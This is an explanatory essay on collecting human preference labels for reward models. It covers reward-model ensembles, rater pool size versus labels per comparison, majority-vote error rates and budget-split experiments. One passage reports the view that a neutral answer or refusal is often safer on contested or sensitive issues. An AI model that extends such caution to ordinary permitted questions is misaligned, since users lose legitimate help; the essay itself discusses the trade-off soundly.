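In theory, a fairly small ensemble is enough. If k reward models each copied one person chosen independently at random, the ensemble's expected squared error on a pair where a share p of the population prefers A would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, that is at most 0.01, however large the population. But nobody has a complete copy of a person's preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that even with a single prompt and exact vote shares for every pair, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

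Their practical method builds an approximate ensemble one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who preferred each answer, not just the majority's choice.
2. Subtract the ensemble's current vote from the annotators' vote on each pair.
3. Train the next model on what is left over.
4. Recalculate all the weights, and repeat from step 2.

If people split 60–40 for A and the first model favours A, the remainder is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which pushes the next model towards B.

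Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets. Three datasets contain human judgments, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per comparison, and the fourth uses scores from AI models. On all four, two to four reward models together had a lower calibration error than the best possible single model that always votes for one answer. The improvement tapered off at around six models. The models were not copies of each other, since they ranked new answers differently.

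That benchmark is easier to beat than it may sound. A model that always picks the majority's choice has an error of 0.16 on a 60–40 split, but a Bradley–Terry model can give that choice a 60% chance and have no error on that pair. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ensembles predict votes better than an ordinary reward model. The advantage of ensembles is that each member can be used to train a separate AI system with its own consistent preferences.

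Some of those systems might have extreme preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on how much weight such outliers can have, but the limit is weak on divisive data. Models that disagree with a random annotator more than β times as often as the best possible model does can have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1). In the MultiPref data, the majority answer got 63% of the votes on average, so even the best model disagrees with about 37% of individual judgments. No model can disagree more than 100% of the time, so β can't usefully exceed about 2.7. At that value, outliers could still have more than half of the total weight.

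A developer with an ensemble can show answers from every model, combine them into one statement, let each user pick a model, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight. In the summaries example, letting users pick is the only option that would reach the average of 3. Choosing at random preserves variety across users, but its average of 1.22 is lower than that of writing short summaries for everyone. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) makes a related criticism of some earlier methods, which produce a set of possible rewards without a direct way to personalise the system for a new user.

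Votes between two answers don't determine what share of people would pick each of three answers as their favourite, so an ensemble that matches every such vote may still get those shares wrong.

### A pool of 10 annotators or 100

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the same number of labels comes from more people. The annotators were 100 real crowdworkers who had compared clips of simulated robots moving, a task that had nothing to do with chatbots. The researchers trained reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 of these people, and then trained simulated robots to run and hop.

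PrefMoE contains four reward models, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes to a clip's score. With ten annotators, PrefMoE did about as well as a similar system with one expert. As the number of annotators grew, the single-expert system got worse, while PrefMoE's performance stayed roughly level. With 100 annotators, robots trained with PrefMoE scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for those trained with the single-expert system.

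For a developer with an ordinary reward model, this result seems to favor a small pool, because the robots moved better when the same number of labels came from fewer people. The score doesn't measure how well the robots satisfy the annotators or anyone else, so ten people may be enough to teach a robot to run but too few to represent a population's taste in poems.

PrefMoE also doesn't preserve disagreement the way an ensemble does. Its router depends on the clip, not the person, so each clip still gets one score for everybody. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns more generally that a method can take diverse preferences into account and still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

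### One system still has to do something

A sceptic might say that these methods only postpone the decision, because a deployed system still has to respond to each request. If 10% of a population believe in a wrong dose of paracetamol, an ensemble that reproduces the population's votes and answers in proportion to them could recommend that dose to one user in ten. Letting users choose a model doesn't always help either, because someone who asks how to sabotage a nuclear reactor would presumably choose the model that explains it.

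Halpern and colleagues accept part of this objection and say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should put a non-negotiable minimum standard first, and admits that this excludes a great many preferences people have. A representative panel can't supply such a standard just by reporting what people prefer, since the standard is meant to overrule some of those preferences.

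When one decision has to apply to everyone, the developer can still record the disagreement. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions so that later courts can use them. A developer that trains on the majority's choice could likewise keep the individual votes and the raters' reasons, and reconsider the decision later without hiring a new panel. Many differences don't need a common decision. If users disagree about how long a summary should be, the system can prompt each user for a preferred length.

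## A few raters or many, on a fixed budget

Premise 6 is that a few raters are enough. Earlier sections gave it some support, since five raters get most of the benefit of averaging and a few judges with good records can match a whole crowd. But a "small panel" can mean few people per comparison or few people in the whole pool, and the premise is much stronger in one case than in the other. A developer also has to decide how many comparisons to label. A budget of 9,000 labels covers 9,000 comparisons once, 1,000 comparisons nine times or 90 comparisons a hundred times.

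Zhang and colleagues give these figures for three public datasets:

| | HH-RLHF (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People in the pool | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

HH-RLHF and PRISM both have one rater per prompt, but PRISM's pool of raters is 13 times as large. HH-RLHF has only one per prompt because Anthropic had raters write their own messages to the model, so nobody else saw the same conversation.

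The HH-RLHF pool was also effectively smaller than its headcount. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on the dataset, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data at the time Anthropic checked. If that share held throughout, those 20 contributed equally, and the other 95 split the rest equally, then the 115 workers count as about 31 equal contributors by Kish's formula. The 115 come from a demographics table that lists 28 "select" workers separately, so the full pool may be somewhat larger.

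In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) report 3,196 raters for Community Alignment, a figure apparently from an earlier release. They treat HH-RLHF as relatively uniform, partly because it has a small pool of raters. But HH-RLHF has only one anonymous label per comparison, so the data would look just as uniform if the raters disagreed all the time.

### Wrong majorities

Suppose 60% of a population prefers answer A, and a developer asks nine randomly chosen people and trains on the majority's choice. The majority is wrong if four or fewer of the nine pick A. Adding up the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 votes for A gives

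Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ = 0.267, for k from 0 to 4

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. The table gives the same figure for other panels and other population shares.

| People per comparison | 52% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 46% | 32% | 6% |
| 9 | 45% | 27% | 2% |
| 25 | 42% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 34% | 2% | almost never |

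Three to five raters, the usual number, are therefore adequate only when most people agree. On very close questions even 101 people are often wrong, but a mistake there matters little, since B would please 48% of people instead of 52%. The average loss is larger on the 60–40 questions. With nine raters, a 27% chance of choosing the answer that is 20 points less popular gives an average loss of 5.3 points, compared with 1.8 on the 52–48 questions and 1.2 on the 80–20 ones.

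These figures matter to a developer who needs the right answer on each pair, for example to build a set of reference labels. A reward model can learn from labels that are often wrong if it is trained on enough of them. Suppose each pair contains one poem that rhymes and one that doesn't, and 60% of people prefer the one that rhymes. If 900 people each judge a different pair, the rhyming poem wins about 540 to 360, a margin 6.1 times its standard error. If nine people judge each of 100 pairs and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, it wins about 73 to 27, a margin 5.3 times its standard error. Each majority label is more likely to be right, but the full set contains less evidence that people like rhyme. Keeping all nine votes on each pair would restore that evidence, but the model would still have only 100 pairs from which to learn everything else.

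### Why a small pool has a limit

So far each label has come from a different, randomly chosen person. In practice the same people label hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so each rater's tastes affect many labels. If the population picks the rhyming poem 60% of the time and one rater picks it 70% of the time, that rater's preference for rhyme is consistently 10 percentage points above the population's.

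Suppose standing leans average zero across the population and have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average lean of five randomly chosen raters then has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. Labeling more comparisons doesn't reduce this, because the same five leans affect every comparison the group labels. With 500 raters, the standard deviation is about 0.45 points.

A fuller formula includes all three quantities. Let N be the number of comparisons, K the number of labels on each, and m the number of people in the pool, who all do equal shares of the work. The expected squared error of the pool's estimate of how often people prefer rhyme is

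τ²/N + λ²/m + s²/(NK)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true share from one pair of poems to the next, λ is the standard deviation of the raters' leans, and s² is the remaining variance in a single vote. The table uses τ = 15 points and λ = 10 points. Votes coded as 0 and 100 with an average of 60 have a total variance of 2,400, and subtracting τ² and λ² leaves 2,075 for s².

| Comparisons | Labels per comparison | People in the pool | Typical error, points |
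|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1 | 5 | 4.50 |
| 90,000 | 1 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1,800 | 5 | 5 | 4.51 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 500 | 0.67 |
| 1,800 | 5 | 500 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 100 | 500 | 1.71 |

Keeping five raters and increasing the budget tenfold removes 0.03 points of error, while spreading the original budget across 500 raters cuts the error by 85%. If only 52% of the population preferred rhyme, about a third of five-person pools would lean against it on average, however long they worked.

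A small panel could work if the recruiter chose five people whose leans cancel, but the recruiter would need to know how each person leans relative to the population. After 400 comparisons per person, the rate at which each rater picks rhyme has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is precise enough to compare the five with one another. Comparing them with the population also requires a large sample of that population, which is the expense the small panel was meant to avoid. The recruiter would have to do this again for every taste that matters, since five people whose leans on rhyme cancel may all like long answers.

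### What a few raters do better

A developer can get to know 20 raters. Anthropic looked at how well its most prolific workers wrote and how varied their conversations were, and invited the best to a Slack channel. There it sent them more advanced instructions, such as to ask the model for a very short answer and reward it for complying. The workers could also report problems. Some pointed out that one type of model responded slowly, which cut their earnings, and Anthropic raised the pay.

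Close contact of this kind should help raters apply guidelines the same way, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, on roughly 320 examples, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's screened InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who had labelled none of the training data. A large pool can also be trained. All of Community Alignment's raters went through a training phase and attention tests, and people audited their written explanations.

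With fewer raters, each one also gives more labels, which makes it easier to judge how reliable they are. Suppose a rater would match trusted answers 70% of the time. The estimate of that rate has a standard error of 10.5 points after 19 comparisons, the median per rater in PRISM, and 5.6 points after 67, the median in Community Alignment. If 20 people really supplied 80% of HH-RLHF, each judged nearly 6,800 comparisons, which would be enough for a standard error of 0.6 points. But almost none of those comparisons had a trusted answer or a second rater's label to check against.

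Having several raters label the same comparison also lets a developer measure how much they agree. In *KαLOS finds Consensus*, a paper about labelling objects in images, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026) call measures of agreement essential for refining guidelines and detecting systematic errors while a dataset is being made. A developer can do this with a large pool of raters, as long as some comparisons get several labels.

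The cost of training is a better argument for hiring few people. Suppose training one rater costs as much as 50 labels, the total budget is worth 10,000 labels, and each comparison gets one label. With the same leans and variances as before, the results are:

| People in the pool | Labels the developer can still afford | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,750 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 9,000 | 2.29 |
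| 50 | 7,500 | 1.52 |
| 120 | 4,000 | 1.19 |
| 180 | 1,000 | 1.69 |

The best pool has about 120 people, even though training them takes 60% of the money. Five raters would be far too few.

A smaller pool is better when raters are expensive to train and much alike. If training one rater costs as much as 1,000 labels and raters' consistent biases have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the best pool has about six people. Checking drug doses might be like this, since pharmacists are expensive and should mostly give the same answer.

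### Experiments on dividing a budget

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and raters when the labels serve to test AI models. In *Forest vs Tree*, they simulated such tests, using five datasets to make the raters' disagreements realistic. In each test, raters label a set of items, and two models label the same items as many times as the raters do. Model A draws its labels from the same spread of opinion as the raters, while model B's labels contain extra noise, so A is better by construction. The researchers counted how many labels a tester needs to show this with statistical significance, trying budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and from 1 to 500 raters per item.

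The table shows the smallest budget that worked at one noise level and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Dataset | Comparing majority votes | Comparing the full split of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
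| D3code (offensive text, 21 countries) | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible labels | 250 labels, 1 rater | 250 labels, 40 raters |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible labels | 500 labels, 100 raters | 250 labels, 240 raters |

For majority votes, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets. Taking a majority of many labels hides model B's noise, which makes B harder to tell apart from A, while the number of items falls. For the full split of votes, the best number of raters per item was always at least 40. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the work for a wider audience and conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often not enough. Their conclusion fits the right-hand column much better than the left.

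The right-hand column also shows how artificial the simulation is. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 raters per item covers eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 raters per item cover one tweet. One tweet can be enough in the simulation because B's noise affects every item. Real models do well on some prompts and badly on others, and a test on one tweet wouldn't show that variation. Pandita and Korn's team say they didn't explore other kinds of noise or check the results on newly collected data.

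The simulation also treated each label as if it came from a new person, so it left out raters' consistent biases. Pandita, Welty and colleagues corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026) by resampling real labels. For DICES, where every rater judged every conversation, they drew one group of raters and used it for all the conversations in a simulated test. They compared this with drawing new raters for each conversation, which breaks the link between one person's judgments. For the toxicity data, they kept together the batches of 20 comments that the same people had rated.

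Their measure here was the average distance between how the models' votes split and how the raters' votes split. Keeping track of the raters raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. The budget needed stayed at 1,000 labels for DICES and rose from 500 to 1,000 for toxicity. With a smaller difference between the models, the best number rose only from 80 to 100 for DICES and from 8 to 10 for toxicity, but both budgets rose from 1,000 to 2,500 labels. Since 100 was the largest number of raters they tried, the best number for DICES may be higher.

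In the DICES test, everyone in the pool rated every conversation, so going from 40 to 100 raters increased both the pool and the number of ratings per conversation. A developer can't tell from the result which of the two helped. The limit set by standing leans suggests that the larger pool accounted for much of the improvement. A result for majority votes fits that explanation. With the smaller difference between models, 25,000 labels were enough when each conversation had new raters, but no budget up to 50,000 was enough when the same people judged every conversation.

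Other studies also find that the best split between raters and items depends on what the tester measures. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), adding raters helped more than adding items when the test measured the size of the models' errors, but adding items helped more when it counted how many items each model won. Measuring the size of errors required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

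*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of translation quality, compared one rating on each of n documents with two ratings on each of half as many. Single ratings produced more consistent rankings of translation systems. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested the same choice on conversations that several people had labelled for emotion. Spreading a fixed number of labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better at 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.

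### From testing models to training them

Most of these experiments are about testing finished models, and none of them trained a reward model. A tester wants to know which of two models is closer to people's judgments on a sample of items, but a reward model must score answers that no rater has seen, so it probably benefits more from a wide range of comparisons. That favours fewer labels per comparison than the tests of full vote splits suggest, unless the developer wants the model to predict those splits.

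The robot experiment with 10 to 100 annotators trained reward models, but it didn't test them against a population's preferences or vary the number of labels per comparison.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) has a design that would suit the missing experiment. It trains a classifier on a budget of 12,000 labels, spent either on labeling 12,000 examples once or on labeling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority vote. A developer could do the same with preference labels and also vary the number of raters, running each version once with ten people and once with 500. The developer would then compare how well the resulting reward models predicted the votes of a large, separate sample of people. If raters' standing leans are as large as in the examples here, the number of raters should matter more than whether each comparison gets one label or three.

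Without that experiment, a developer has to rely on the arithmetic, which favours something close to Community Alignment's design when the target is a population's taste. Each of its raters chose answers to some shared prompts and to some prompts they wrote themselves. The 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters account for at least 25,820 choices, or about 11% of the total. That is enough to measure how people's choices differ and to find raters or instructions that need attention, leaving the rest of the budget for new comparisons.
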